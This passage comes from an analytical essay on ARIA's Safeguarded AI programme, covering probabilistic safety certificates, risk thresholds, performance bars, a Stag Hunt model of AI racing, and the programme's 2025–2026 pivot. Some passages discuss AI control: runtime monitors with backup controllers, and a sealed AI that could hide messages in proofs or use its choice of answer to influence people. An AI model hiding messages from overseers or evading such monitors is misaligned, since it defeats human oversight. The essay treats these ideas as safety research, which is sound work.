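which is a fall of about 13%. The certificate proves that the tower runs dry before it fills with probability at most 1/243, or 0.41%. The exact figure is 0.07%. A council with a safety bar of 0.1% would have to reject a perfectly good controller on this evidence, unless somebody found a better $V$.

If the designers leave the target empty and set $\varepsilon$ to 0, the certificate becomes a barrier certificate like the one described earlier for the waterworks, apart from a change of scale. It then limits the risk of harm for as long as the system runs but does not guarantee success. With a target, the protection ends once the system reaches it, because the definition allows the system to enter an unsafe state afterwards. That is acceptable for an aircraft that only has to land. For a waterworks, the designers could include the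 date in the state and make the end of the summer the target.

### From the proof to a trained network

Žikelić and colleagues train the policy and $V$ together as two neural networks. The last layer of $V$'s network ensures that $V$ is never negative, so a verifier has to check only the other three conditions. It can't check infinitely many states, so it checks that $V$ falls at each point on a grid by slightly more than the certificate requires. The extra margin depends on the spacing of the grid and on how quickly the two networks and the system can change between neighbouring points. If every grid point passes, the states in between pass as well. If a point fails, the verifier returns it as a counterexample for further training and makes the grid finer.

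They tested the method on three small control problems: a two-dimensional system with limited controls, a pendulum that the policy must balance despite random disturbances, and an agent that must steer past two obstacles. Each network had two hidden layers of 128 units, and each run could take three hours. For comparison, they extended an older kind of certificate that proves only that the system will reach its target, and worked out a safety bound from it afterwards.

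| Task | Highest probability proved, reach-avoid certificate | Highest probability proved, older certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | No proof found |

In another experiment, they started from policies with only a fifth as much preliminary training. They found no proof for any of the three when they kept these policies fixed and searched only for $V$. When they let the policy change as well, they proved 96.7% for the two-dimensional system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still nothing for the pendulum. This supports Dalrymple's plan to train policies for verifiability, because a policy that does well in ordinary training may be impossible to certify without changing it.

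The proofs in the table bound the total probability of failure at between 6.7% and 9.6%, which is 670 to 960 times the limit in Dalrymple's formula. The gap in actual safety may be much smaller, because the bounds may be loose and also count failures to reach the target. The number of grid points is a more serious problem. With 100 divisions per variable, a grid has 10,000 points for two variables and $10^{20}$ for ten, and a real water network has thousands of variables.

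### One probability for two thresholds

A reach-avoid certificate uses one number, $r$, for both of the council's thresholds, a weakness it shares with the strawberry theorem. If $r$ is 95%, the policy succeeds with probability at least 95%, and the probability that it does harm before succeeding is at most 5%. To lower the limit on harm to 0.01%, the council would have to raise $r$ to 99.99%, which would also mean requiring 99.99% reliability from the pumps.

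The council can keep the thresholds separate by asking for two certificates for the same policy. A barrier certificate could show that the risk of harm is at most 0.01%, and a reach-avoid certificate could show that the policy succeeds with probability at least 95%. Either arrangement is mathematically possible, so the people who write the requirements decide which to use.

Dalrymple's own deployment rule contains only the limit on unsafe trajectories. He says that the AI assistants should help define task success quantitatively, but the rule sets no minimum level of success, so a controller that leaves the pumps off could still pass.

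### Who was to choose the number

Dalrymple gave this job to a part of the programme called TA2.4, the "sociotechnical gate". It was to develop ways for varied groups to deliberate about acceptable risks and safety specifications, propose bargaining solutions where their aims conflicted, and make the go/no-go decision on every deployment, release or publication. It would use the proven bounds to make sure "benefits exceed risks in expectation".

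A controller can pass this test and fail the $p\%$ rule, or the reverse. Suppose the rule's bar is 0.01%. A controller that prevents ten illnesses a summer, and has a 0.02% chance of causing one, has an excellent balance of benefits and risks but fails the rule. A controller with a 0.005% chance of killing all 50,000 residents of a town passes the rule. It causes 2.5 deaths in expectation, so if it saves only one life a summer, its risks exceed its benefits. The thesis doesn't explain which test takes priority.

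In the revised thesis, Dalrymple moved this work to the part of the programme that builds shared tools, renamed it TA1.4 and left out the phrase about expected benefits. He planned to fund social science teams for tasks that included "setting acceptable risk thresholds". In October 2024, the programme offered £3.4 million for the work and published a list of open problems. One was how representative groups could deliberate about both risk thresholds and "success conditions", which would give the performance bar a similar origin to the safety bar. Another was how to bargain when people's risk tolerances are irreconcilable. The funding call mentions the multi-criterion method of Dima and colleagues as a possible starting point, but that method takes the limits on good and bad events as given.

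The call's most concrete suggestion is a societal risk curve, which regulators use for nuclear power and aviation. It shows how often people will accept accidents of each size. A council might accept one accident in 1,000 years that kills at least one person, and one in 100,000 years that kills at least 100. Such a curve would fix two defects of the $10^{-4}$ formula, because it distinguishes a single death from a mass poisoning and refers to a definite period. It could also apply to all the towns together. But people would still have to choose the curve, and the call lists how to elicit one among the problems to solve. Dalrymple's programme later funded six teams in this area.

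None of these documents gives a method for choosing $p$. That is defensible, since no engineer has the authority to decide how much risk a town should bear, but it means the most precise part of the design depended on a procedure that nobody had yet invented.

### The definition of May 2024

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, generalises the gatekeeper into a definition of a guaranteed safe AI system, which consists of a policy, a world-model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification assigns each combination of policy and world-model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier calculates or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result lies in "some permissible set". For a safety bar of 0.01%, the number could be the probability of a violation, and the permissible set would run from 0 to 0.0001. The paper does not specify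 the permissible set. It says only that the specification should reflect society's criteria for risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.

The definition contains no performance condition, so a policy that does nothing can be guaranteed safe. However, the paper uses "safety" broadly to cover the most important requirements for correct behaviour, and several of its examples include the task in the specification. A household robot has to do its chores and avoid hurting anyone. A program that translates computer code has to preserve what the code does and avoid security holes. A performance bar could be included in the specification in the same way and backed by a proof. No example includes a limit on how often a robot may fail to tidy a room, and if a single number covers both chores and injuries, the same level of reliability must apply to both.

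The self-driving car example is more flexible. Its specification is a "rulebook" that ranks the rules, so that avoiding a pedestrian can take precedence over staying in lane. In situations the car wasn't designed for, a backup system has to follow only a smaller set of core rules. This design sacrifices performance before safety, a priority that a single combined probability can't express.

The paper also ranks verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. At level 9, the true risk is never higher than the stated bound. At level 7, the estimate would become correct if the verifier ran forever, but its error at any given moment is unknown. Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, but Dalrymple's revised programme thesis also accepts level 7 because, he says, he isn't sure proofs will be feasible. This weakens the bar considerably,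 since a level 7 verifier could estimate a risk of 0.008% after a week of computing when the true risk is above 0.01%.

### Whether anyone can find the proofs

A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* doubted that model-checking could work for a model of the world, even in principle. The methods the commenter knew query the neural network in one state after another, build a table of what happens next, and check the table. When there are too many states to visit, one can either stop early and miss some, or merge similar states and get a result that depends on how well they are merged.

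Dalrymple agreed that merging is essential and expected AI systems to learn how to do it. He thought the results could still be sound if the merged model kept a range of probabilities. Suppose one group contains every state in which the tower is between 40% and 50% full. The chance of falling below 40% within an hour is 1% from some of these states and 3% from others. The merged model records the range from 1% to 3%, and the checker uses the worst value, 3%. The final bound may be much too pessimistic, but it can't be too optimistic. A policy with too loose a bound stays contained, so "the failure is a flop rather than a foom". "Foom" is slang for an AI system that rapidly improves itself beyond human control.

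The reply is right about a single failed proof, as long as people keep to the rule. After years of failed proofs, they would be tempted to raise $p$, to drop awkward conditions from $I$ or to accept weaker evidence, as the August 2024 thesis already does to some extent. A failed proof also doesn't end the acute risk period, because other developers can keep releasing systems without any proof.

Dalrymple did not expect existing model-checkers to scale well. He wanted powerful AI to guide the search for proofs, and he wanted certificates to combine several kinds of argument instead of relying on one enormous grid. He thought the hardest part was developing a framework for building world-models out of smaller ones, and he hoped others would reach the same conclusion.

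*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written later by a co-author of the position paper, names an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive criticisms. In the discussion below it, one commenter called it "risible" to claim that anybody would be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. Another defended parts of the plan but thought that much of it would work only with AI so good that the plan would no longer matter. Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed getting around this timing problem by training an AI system only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a proof checker, so that it could become an expert at proofs without learning much about people or the outside world.

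Harm is hard to formalize, even with a perfect proof system. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a robust rule against "harmful" advice from a chatbot would need a very detailed world-model, because whether advice does harm may depend on many facts about the world. A measurable stand-in for harm would be easier to write down, but a strong search could exploit it as it could exploit the town's gauge readings. They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what a system should do, and that AI can help draft these statements and find cases where drafts disagree. That is a fair answer to approaches that optimize a written goal, but someone still has to build the detailed world-model.

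In the same discussion, a commenter asked how anyone could produce a sound model of human psychology, one that includes everything people might do. Dalrymple and colleagues would again rely on wide uncertainty about people, and require the proof to hold for every behaviour the world-model allows. This works for a controller that can keep the taps running however people use water. For a system that talks to people, the model would have to include every way somebody might react to a sentence, and it may then be impossible to prove that any sentence is safe.

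The remaining objection is that a proof holds only for the model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world-model at least lets others see and challenge them. They add that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that accurate world-models are possible. This argument is not enough, because the accurate model might exist only inside a neural network that nobody can read, and the gatekeeper needs one that people can audit.

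Their practical defence is to use monitors after deployment that compare incoming data with the model, and to have a simple backup controller take over if the two disagree. In one design that Dalrymple cites, the main controller can take each action only after a verifier certifies that the backup could still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If certification fails or takes too long, the backup takes over at once. This is safe because the verifier certified before the previous action that the backup could recover from it.

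The commenter who had called the claims risible liked the idea of monitoring but thought it would be pointless for anyone who really believed they had a guarantee. But the guarantee is conditional, and the monitors check whether its condition still holds. Martinez Suñe made a related point to a critic who believed supporters of the approach were promising failure rates of 0%. The specification can itself contain probabilities of harm, and the aim is to put a limit on them.

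By 2026, ARIA had dropped the machine-learning work meant to produce certified controllers, and the programme was looking for evidence in software instead. Its *Safeguarded AI* page invited teams to find out which ambitious, "security-critical systems we can verify today", given the advances in AI and formal methods. Software suits the approach much better than a town does, because the code itself supplies most of the model and it is easier to state what a program should do than what counts as harming a person. Success with software would show that AI can find long and difficult proofs, but a controller for a town's pumps and pipes would still need an accurate model of the town and a value of $p$ that its residents accept.

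## 2024: how much performance the programme asked for

A controller that leaves the pumps off can pass the gatekeeper's check, but nobody would buy it. Dalrymple addressed this problem in the February 2024 thesis through the programme's goals, under which a certified system that performed badly would count against the research.

### What a certified controller had to beat

TA2, the machine-learning part of the programme, was to train a controller for a complex system, at least in simulation. The controller had to come with proven safety bounds, and it had to perform better and be more resilient to adverse events than "non-certified baselines". This was meant to answer people who Dalrymple expected would object that AI systems with provable safety could never be economically competitive. TA3, the applications part, was to get an organisation to keep such a system in everyday use. This was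 meant to answer the objection that the economy would adopt mainstream AI regardless of what anyone proved. Dalrymple wrote that safety doesn't matter unless a system is "an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives".

For its final demonstration, the programme had to improve on existing operations, which is a different test from beating uncertified AI. Suppose the town's engineers keep the taps running all summer with probability 0.90, and an uncertified AI controller does so with probability 0.95. A certified controller at 0.93 improves on existing operations but misses TA2's goal. That goal also gets harder to meet as language models improve. When Dalrymple invited proposals for TA2 in April 2025, his example of a non-certified baseline was "LLM agent loops", in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again.

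The application teams were to supply the actual numbers. Dalrymple wanted application areas with an existing predictor or controller for comparison and with problems in a range of sizes. For example, a waterworks with one pump is almost trivial to run, existing methods can handle a town's water system, and good control of a whole region's pumps and reservoirs might be a breakthrough. In August 2024, Dalrymple asked teams to write the first models and specifications by hand and to design tests for controllers. Organisations already running such systems would provide information about the systems' current performance, and the specifications would become benchmarks for the whole programme.

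This is a sensible way to set a performance bar, since the people who would use a controller know what counts as an improvement. But ARIA also promised to tailor the programme's AI systems to these problems. If a benchmark scored only the pressure at the town's gauges, the tailoring would produce a controller that keeps the pressure right at the gauges but not necessarily elsewhere.

In Future of Life Institute's *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, an interview recorded in late 2024, Dalrymple said he was aiming for about £1 billion a year in value from each demonstration problem. He put the cost of balancing Britain's power grid at about £3 billion a year. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) gave a higher figure of £7 billion over 2022/3, so even a small improvement would save a lot of money. To reach Dalrymple's target,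 a grid controller would have to save between a seventh and a third of the balancing cost.

It isn't obvious that a certified controller can win at all. If $J(\pi)$ is the performance of a policy, then

$$\max_{\pi \text{ certified}} J(\pi) \le \max_{\pi} J(\pi)$$

because every certified policy is also a policy. A certified controller can beat an uncertified one only if the uncertified one falls short of the best possible. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Dalrymple gave a reason to expect this. Language models had recently improved most in mathematics and programming, where computers can test the answers, so more computing power buys more feedback. Engineering lacked such tests, but a formal model of a waterworks would let a verifier check huge numbers of plans. He guessed that training against the verifier would produce more capability than training against another language model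 that judges the answers.

The guess is plausible, but the gain comes from the model and the automatic tests. A competitor could use both, skip the safety proof and come out ahead again. Dalrymple acknowledged that somebody could get the capabilities without the safety, and said this was partly why he wanted an organisation with unusually robust governance to do the work.

Checking a controller while it runs also costs performance. In the August 2024 revision, Dalrymple asks for high performance in typical situations but accepts worse performance from the backup policy that takes over when verification fails. Suppose the main policy cuts pumping costs by 10% compared with the engineers, while the backup raises them by 20% because it always keeps the tower nearly full. If the backup does a fraction $f$ of the pumping, the overall saving is

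$$0.10(1-f) - 0.20f = 0.10 - 0.30f$$

The certified system outperforms the engineers only if the backup handles less than a third of the work. A stricter safety threshold or looser proofs would trigger the backup more often, so a controller could lose its commercial advantage without coming close to an accident.

### From a ceiling to a floor

Unlike the 98% cap of August 2023, which was meant to remove an incentive to seize power, the performance goals of 2024 are minimums. They address the commercial danger that people will use uncertified systems if certified ones achieve too little.

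The council could use the engineers' 0.90 as both the minimum and the cap, accepting any safe policy that beats it and giving no extra credit for a higher score. Dalrymple doesn't propose this in either 2024 version of the thesis, and neither version caps the task score. It is unclear whether he had given up the cap or just left such details to whoever would design the training. In March 2024, he added a note to the December 2022 post saying that he no longer used "OAA" as a proper noun, though he still considered Safeguarded AI to be an open agency architecture. The note is about that early draft and the cap comes from a later post, so the note doesn't show whether he had dropped the cap.

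Without a cap, little in the thesis stops the training loop from maximizing performance up to the safety bound. The loop is a variant of deep reinforcement learning, which maximizes reward by default, and every improvement counts towards a benchmark score. The main restraints are the narrow domain in which each policy acts and the limited period its guarantee covers. These may well be enough for a controller that can only set pump speeds, but they are much weaker for another use Dalrymple had in mind, defending humanity against rogue AI systems.

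Dalrymple also argues in his interview for asking for a maximum. He describes a powerful AI system sealed inside a secure computer. People give it an optimization problem with a unique best solution, and it must produce that solution and a proof that it is correct and unique. A checker inside the computer verifies the proof. Only the solution comes out, because the system could hide a message in the proof. Since only one answer is acceptable, the system can't use its choice of answer to influence anyone.

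Many policies may meet a performance bar, so the AI can still choose among them and could use that choice to send a message. Requiring the single highest-scoring policy would reduce this opportunity, but it conflicts with capping performance, which reduces the AI's incentive to gain power.

A more careful problem statement might achieve both. The council could ask for the policy that changes the town least among those that meet both thresholds, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. This problem has a single answer and gives no reward for extra performance. But it requires a good measure of change, which Dalrymple's August 2023 list lacked. Proving that no better answer exists is also usually much harder than proving that one policy is good enough. Dalrymple would also accept a nearly unique answer, with a proven limit on how much influence the system could have through it.

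### The value that safe AI must keep

The thesis does set a numerical performance requirement, but for a whole economy. Dalrymple hoped for a scientific consensus that people could restrict frontier AI to systems with quantitative guarantees and still make the world safe for superhuman agents in under 15 years. In the meantime, the guaranteed systems would have to deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. He argued that the major players could then rationally agree to this path. The 5% figure is compatible with beating baselines, since safe AI might do a few tasks very well and not attempt most others.

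Dalrymple supports these figures with a game between two players, who could be companies or countries. Each chooses a safe design or mainstream AI. An accident is worth 0 to both players, and winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out well is worth 1. A safe design that turns out well is worth

$$\alpha = \alpha_0(1-\gamma^T) + \gamma^T$$

Here $T$ is the number of years for which the players restrict themselves, $\alpha_0$ is the share of mainstream AI's value that they keep during those years, and $\gamma$ is the yearly discount factor. A fraction $1-\gamma^T$ of the total discounted value of AI falls within the restricted period, after which the players receive the full value.

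Dalrymple sets $\gamma$ to $1/1.0533$, using the American central bank's interest rate at the time. For his picture of a successful programme, he takes $T$ as 10 years and $\alpha_0$ as 16.9%:

$$\alpha = 0.169 \times 0.405 + 0.595 \approx 0.66$$

So a player who gives up 83% of AI's value for ten years still keeps about 66% of the total. Nearly 60 of those 66 percentage points come from after the tenth year.

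The payoffs depend on several more assumptions:

- The probability of an accident is 0.6% if a safe design wins the race and 50% if mainstream AI wins.
- Two players who make the same choice each win half the time. If only one chooses mainstream AI, that player wins with probability 95%.
- A player who loses to mainstream AI keeps 10% of the winner's value, while a player who loses to a safe design keeps at least 99%.

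If both choose safe designs, each can expect

$$0.994 \times 0.995 \times 0.66 \approx 0.66$$

where 0.995 averages the winner's full value and the loser's 99%. A player who switches to mainstream AI while the other stays safe gets

$$0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.994 \times 0.99 \times 0.66 \approx 0.51$$

The player who stayed safe gets

$$0.05 \times 0.994 \times 0.66 + 0.95 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 \approx 0.08$$

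If both choose mainstream AI, each gets $0.5 \times (0.5 + 0.05) \approx 0.28$.

| Own choice | Other player chooses safe | Other player chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Two safe players are in a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither can gain by switching alone. A player who switched to a mainstream design would win the race almost every time, but half of those wins would end in an accident, so the player's payoff would fall from 0.66 to 0.51. Two mainstream players are also in equilibrium, because switching to a safe design would lower a player's payoff from 0.28 to 0.08.

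Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out that both players prefer the stag and will hunt it if each can be sure the other will too.

Without that assurance, mainstream AI is the less risky choice. A player who chooses safe and guesses wrong about the other gets 0.08 instead of 0.28, a loss of 0.20. One who chooses mainstream and guesses wrong gets 0.51 instead of 0.66, a loss of 0.15. Choosing safe is therefore better only if the other player will do so with a probability of at least

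$$\frac{0.20}{0.20+0.15} \approx 57\%$$

More players make this harder. If a company has ten rivals who decide independently, and a single defector does as much damage as in the two-player game, each rival must be about 94% likely to choose the safe option.

### How large a share, for how long

Dalrymple's assumptions make it possible to check the 5% and the 15 years. Two safe players have no reason to switch if

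$$0.989\alpha \ge 0.475 + 0.049\alpha$$

which requires $\alpha$ to be at least 0.505. The share of value that safe AI must keep during the restricted period is then

$$\alpha_0 \ge \frac{0.505-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma^T}$$

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. A similar calculation shows when a safe design also becomes the less risky choice, which requires an $\alpha$ of about 0.71.

| Length of restriction | Share needed for two safe players to be in equilibrium | Share needed for safe to be the less risky choice |
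|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0% | 0% |
| 10 years | 0% | 28% |
| 15 years | 9% | 46% |
| 20 years | 23% | 55% |

At ten years, the equilibrium holds even if safe AI earns nothing in the meantime, and this remains true up to about 13 years. A 5% share is enough for about 14 years. At 15 years, the minimum is almost 9%, so the thesis's 5% is slightly too low. With a 5% share for 15 years, a player gets 0.48 by staying safe and 0.50 by defecting.

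The 5% therefore matters only in a narrow range of cases, and the length of the restriction matters much more. The last column gives a more useful performance bar. Dalrymple's successful programme keeps 16.9% for ten years, which makes cooperation possible, but it would have to keep 28% before a player with no idea what the other player would do should choose a safe design.

All these figures are sensitive to the discount rate. If investors expect a 10% annual return, $\alpha$ falls to 0.49 for the successful programme, and two safe players are no longer in equilibrium. At 1%, the players could wait almost 70 years with no income from AI. Dalrymple similarly estimated in the Future of Life Institute interview that people could hold off on full superintelligence for about 12 years at market interest rates, and for much longer if governments adopted a lower rate for AI, as some people recommend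 for climate change.

### The assumed accident probabilities

The 50% estimate for mainstream AI reflects ignorance. Dalrymple looks for the estimate that limits how wrong it could be. If the estimated probability of an accident is $a$, the largest possible error is the larger of $a$ and $1-a$, which is smallest when $a$ is one half.

The same reasoning would also give a 50% risk for safe designs, for which Dalrymple assumes 0.6% without deriving it. He presumably thinks proofs justify the lower figure, but then evidence about mainstream AI should also be able to justify a figure other than 50%. Many people who build mainstream AI would put its risk lower, and they choose based on their own beliefs.

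| Probability of an accident with mainstream AI | Share needed for 10 years | Share needed for 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 9% |
| 40% | 3% | 27% |
| 25% | 40% | 55% |
| 10% | 78% | 83% |

A company that estimates the risk at 10% would need safe AI to keep 78% of mainstream AI's value for ten years. At the successful programme's 16.9%, joint safety is an equilibrium only if the risk is above about 34%. Below that, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting even though both would prefer joint safety. Dalrymple includes a similar test with a 1% discount rate, which helps his case a great deal because cooperation then becomes an equilibrium once the risk is above roughly 9%.

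The 0.6% risk for safe designs hardly matters by comparison. It could rise to about 24% before two safe players were no longer in equilibrium, because mainstream AI's 50% risk would still be much worse. No government should accept a 24% chance of catastrophe, so the game doesn't give a usable safety threshold. It does imply a trade-off between safety and performance, in which, over a ten-year restriction, one extra percentage point of accident risk harms each player about as much as losing 1.6 percentage points of $\alpha_0$.

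That rate depends on how bad an accident is. With the numbers in the thesis, losing the race to well-behaved mainstream AI is nine tenths as bad as an accident, since it is worth 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks an accident could kill everyone would probably put the two much further apart. If a decade of lost income is trivial next to extinction, $\alpha$ is close to 1, and safe designs become attractive even at a fairly low risk of accident. In Dalrymple's main example, a safe design would already be the less risky choice if the loser kept more than about 30% instead of 10%.

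### Who would pay for it

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Dalrymple said the largest burden of safeguarded AI for a company such as OpenAI would probably be changing its business model. The company could no longer serve one product to everybody over the web, and it would need tools for writing specifications, several layers of verification and new institutions for making decisions. He did not expect the initial training of the AI model to change much, and thought the later training might even become more cost-effective.

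Dalrymple said that safeguarded AI won't provide remote workers who can step into any job, because only a minority of valuable work can be defined precisely enough, or is worth defining. He gave 15% of the economy as an illustration, close to the 16.9% in the thesis. This share measures how many tasks the method can cover, so a water controller that beats every baseline would barely raise it. To keep 28%, the programme would need to extend formal specification to many more kinds of work.

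Dalrymple also compared his proposal with what AI companies had said they would do. Several had published safety policies under which they would stop if a model became capable of, for example, autonomous cyberattacks and they lacked adequate safeguards. Any income from verified systems is a gain over stopping, and he called his proposal "an economic improvement over what they have claimed that they would do". This argument holds if the companies would keep their word. Otherwise, the relevant comparison is again with unconstrained AI, and choosing safe AI means giving up most of the income during the restricted years.

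A commenter on *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a LessWrong post about the thesis, doubted that companies would voluntarily accept a "95% safety tax". The commenter thought the plan would probably need worldwide enforcement to stop bad actors from relaxing the constraints. In the game, the tax applies only during the restricted period, so the total loss is about a third in Dalrymple's main example. But companies would take that loss in the years when they have to repay their investors, and the gains after the tenth year might go to others.

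Even fairly mild enforcement could help. In Dalrymple's main example, if choosing mainstream AI carries a penalty regardless of what the other player does, a penalty of just over 2% of the value of winning makes a safe design the less risky choice. A penalty of about 20% makes it the better choice even for a player who is certain that the other will defect. Either penalty would work only if someone could detect defectors and collect it from them.

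Dalrymple proposed using special hardware to detect defection. Chips would contain a second processor that checks whether a computation follows the agreed rules and can stop it if it doesn't. He wanted the check to happen inside the device so that owners wouldn't have to reveal what they were computing. The system would work only if most of the chips suitable for frontier training had this second processor, and the parties to an agreement would still need to inspect the factories that make the chips.

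Hardware of this kind can't make people agree about the danger. Dalrymple said the stakes have to be common knowledge, because a player who thinks a rival underestimates the risk will expect the rival to race ahead, and may race as well. He believed the leaders of the frontier companies had this common knowledge, but that many other decision-makers in those companies and in governments did not.

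## 2024 to 2026: the funded programme and what remains of the two bars

Dalrymple hoped that working examples would persuade sceptical companies and governments, and ARIA funded them in stages. It began with £3.5 million for TA1, the mathematics and tools that every other part of the programme would use (ARIA, 2024). In February 2025, ARIA offered another £14.2 million to teams of software developers. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025), a notice for applicants, lists the expected number of teams as three to six.

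ARIA reserved £18 million, about 30% of the budget, for a single non-profit organisation to carry out TA2, the machine learning part of the programme. It planned to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) listed the competition for the full sum in June 2025. The winner would have trained the controllers that had to clear the safety bar and outperform uncertified AI.

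### Nine applications and no published bar

The application teams in TA3 were to supply the actual figures for each problem. ARIA chose nine teams, two of them led by Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

SAILS, which deals with the supply of medicines, is the project ARIA describes most fully. Its leaders, who run a start-up called HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains. They also built a library of mathematical models of the processes involved and picked out the most promising uses for safeguarded AI. They are now working with industrial partners on products meant to cut costs and deliver more drugs on time.

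Those are performance measures, but ARIA sets no levels for them and gives no baseline, result or limit on the probability of harm. A buyer would need all of these. For example, a hospital group might accept at most a 0.1% chance per year of running out of an essential drug, and want costs at least 5% below what its present planners achieve. Meeting the first requirement makes the second harder to meet, since the simplest protection against a shortage is a larger and more expensive stock.

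Neither ARIA's programme page nor its 2026 thesis reports a certified controller from any of the nine teams, or a value of $p$ that a controller had to meet. This is weak evidence about the quality of their work, because the first phase was groundwork and ARIA dropped the second phase before it began. Existing projects were to run to their scheduled end, and a few that had made exceptional progress could be extended.

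### The pivot

The machine-learning work stopped first. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple dated 28 November, explains why. He said every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by the evaluator METR were consistent with this. He now thought that many of the abilities TA2 was meant to develop would soon arrive by default.

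Applications for the £18 million were about to close when Dalrymple mentioned to colleagues that he would more likely than not select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible, but he quickly agreed, as did the chief executive. ARIA moved the money to TA1 to pay for a broader set of tools and faster work on them. Explaining the reasoning, Dei Vilkinsons of HASH, which leads part of that work, writes that people had once thought they must fine-tune frontier models to behave in verification-friendly ways before anyone could use the mathematical tools, but no longer thought so.

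The argument is strong for proof search, because any good general model can look for a proof and a checker will catch its mistakes. It is weaker for certifiable training, which changes the policy until a property of it can be proved. In the experiments by Žikelić and colleagues, no bound could be proved for poorly trained policies until training was allowed to change them. A general AI agent could no doubt write such a training program, but someone still has to run it on a hard control problem and measure how much performance is lost in making the policy provable. After November 2025 the programme no longer had a team responsible for that work or for the goal of beating uncertified controllers.

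The sociotechnical gate was to be the body that approved or refused each deployment. Dalrymple had already moved its research on deliberation into TA1.4, so that research kept its funding. But the gate was meant to judge systems produced by TA2, and there is no certified controller for it to judge. The current description of TA1.4 also contains no go/no-go decision.

ARIA then dropped the second phase of TA3 for a different reason. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of selling AI, in which customers receive a verified product instead of open-ended access to a powerful model through a chat window. ARIA had thought the most dangerous dual-use models might stay out of general circulation, but says rapid progress has proved this wrong.

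A safety bar restrains only the people who have to meet it. If anyone can access a dangerous model directly, a bar on one company's water controllers won't stop someone from using the model to attack waterworks. The town still benefits from a controller with a proven limit on harm. This reason therefore counts against the bar as a way of governing AI in general, but not against its value as an engineering standard.

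### The second thesis

The new thesis appeared in May 2026. Ammann writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will therefore try to make society more resilient to AI that nobody has gated. The programme now has two parts, TA1 for tools and a new TA2 for applications, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end at the end of 2027.

The hoped-for payoff is smaller too. Dalrymple aimed for about £1 billion a year from each demonstration problem, whereas Ammann looks for applications that could be worth hundreds of millions a year once they mature. Like him, she expects real users to compare the results with existing baselines, but she doesn't specify by how much a product must beat them. She also says that ARIA will keep revising what counts as ambitious as AI improves, which makes a fixed performance bar for the programme unlikely.

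Much of the mathematics for a safety bar survives. A specification may still be an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. This is the idea behind Dalrymple's one-in-ten-thousand formula, though the programme has dropped the number. The modelling language must still handle Knightian uncertainty, and reach-avoid supermartingales are still among the certificates. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active work at the University of Birmingham on supermartingales for temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "whenever a pump fails, the pressure recovers within an hour". Kosoy's project, on the learning theory behind the infra-Bayesian part of the original design, has closed.

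Ammann's thesis keeps Dalrymple's combination of a main controller, a monitor and a simple backup, and suggests that teams might certify the whole against "safety, robustness, and performance specifications". The proposal goes further than the thesis's predecessors because a proof would also cover performance, which in 2024 people were to measure against a baseline.

The two proofs would depend on different components. If the backup can always bring the waterworks to a safe state, and the monitor always switches to it in time, the safety proof holds whatever the main controller does. That controller can then be an enormous network that nobody could verify. The performance proof has to cover the main controller too. Suppose again that the main controller cuts pumping costs by 10% and the backup raises them by 20%. To guarantee an overall saving of 4%, someone has to prove that the main controller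 saves 10% when it is in charge and that the backup does no more than a fifth of the pumping. The backup's share depends on how often the monitor raises a false alarm, which in turn depends on how well the world-model predicts an ordinary summer. Ammann offers no worked case, and the performance proof could easily turn out to be the harder of the two.

TA1.4 still has to address who sets the limits by finding processes in which varied groups can deliberate over acceptable risk. Ammann adds that any bargaining method has to cope with incomplete knowledge of what people will accept. Suppose a survey shows only that the highest yearly chance of contamination farmers would tolerate is between 0.1% and 1%, and the highest households would tolerate is between 0.01% and 0.05%. A bar of 0.01% would be acceptable to everybody, but perhaps no controller could meet it. A bar of 0.05% might suit both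 groups, or it might be five times what households would tolerate. The thesis leaves this type of problem to future research.

It also raises a practical difficulty with passing certificates between organisations. The council needs to know that the proof it received applies to the controller now running its pumps rather than last year's version. The supplier may also want to prove its claim without revealing trade secrets. Ammann points to zero-knowledge proofs for this, which show cryptographically that a statement is true without disclosing anything else.

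### When the answer is a plain yes

The move to cybersecurity changes what a threshold is. Dalrymple's leading idea at the time was a formally verified firewall. Power grids and water systems used to be controlled over dedicated wires, but many of those connections now cross the internet, where an intruder could send commands to a town's pumps.

Droughts and pump failures happen at random, so a guarantee about a water controller has to be probabilistic. A program that decides which devices may reach a pump can be deterministic, and a proof can then cover every possible sequence of inputs. In its call for proposals, ARIA gives the example of a control plane for WireGuard, a widely used system for encrypted connections. The control plane hands out the keys and routes that determine which devices can reach each other.

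For the waterworks, let $A$ be the set of permitted connections between engineers' laptops and pumping stations, and $R$ the set of connections that the current keys and routes make possible. The security property is

$$R \subseteq A$$

and an ordinary proof by induction can establish it for as long as the system runs:

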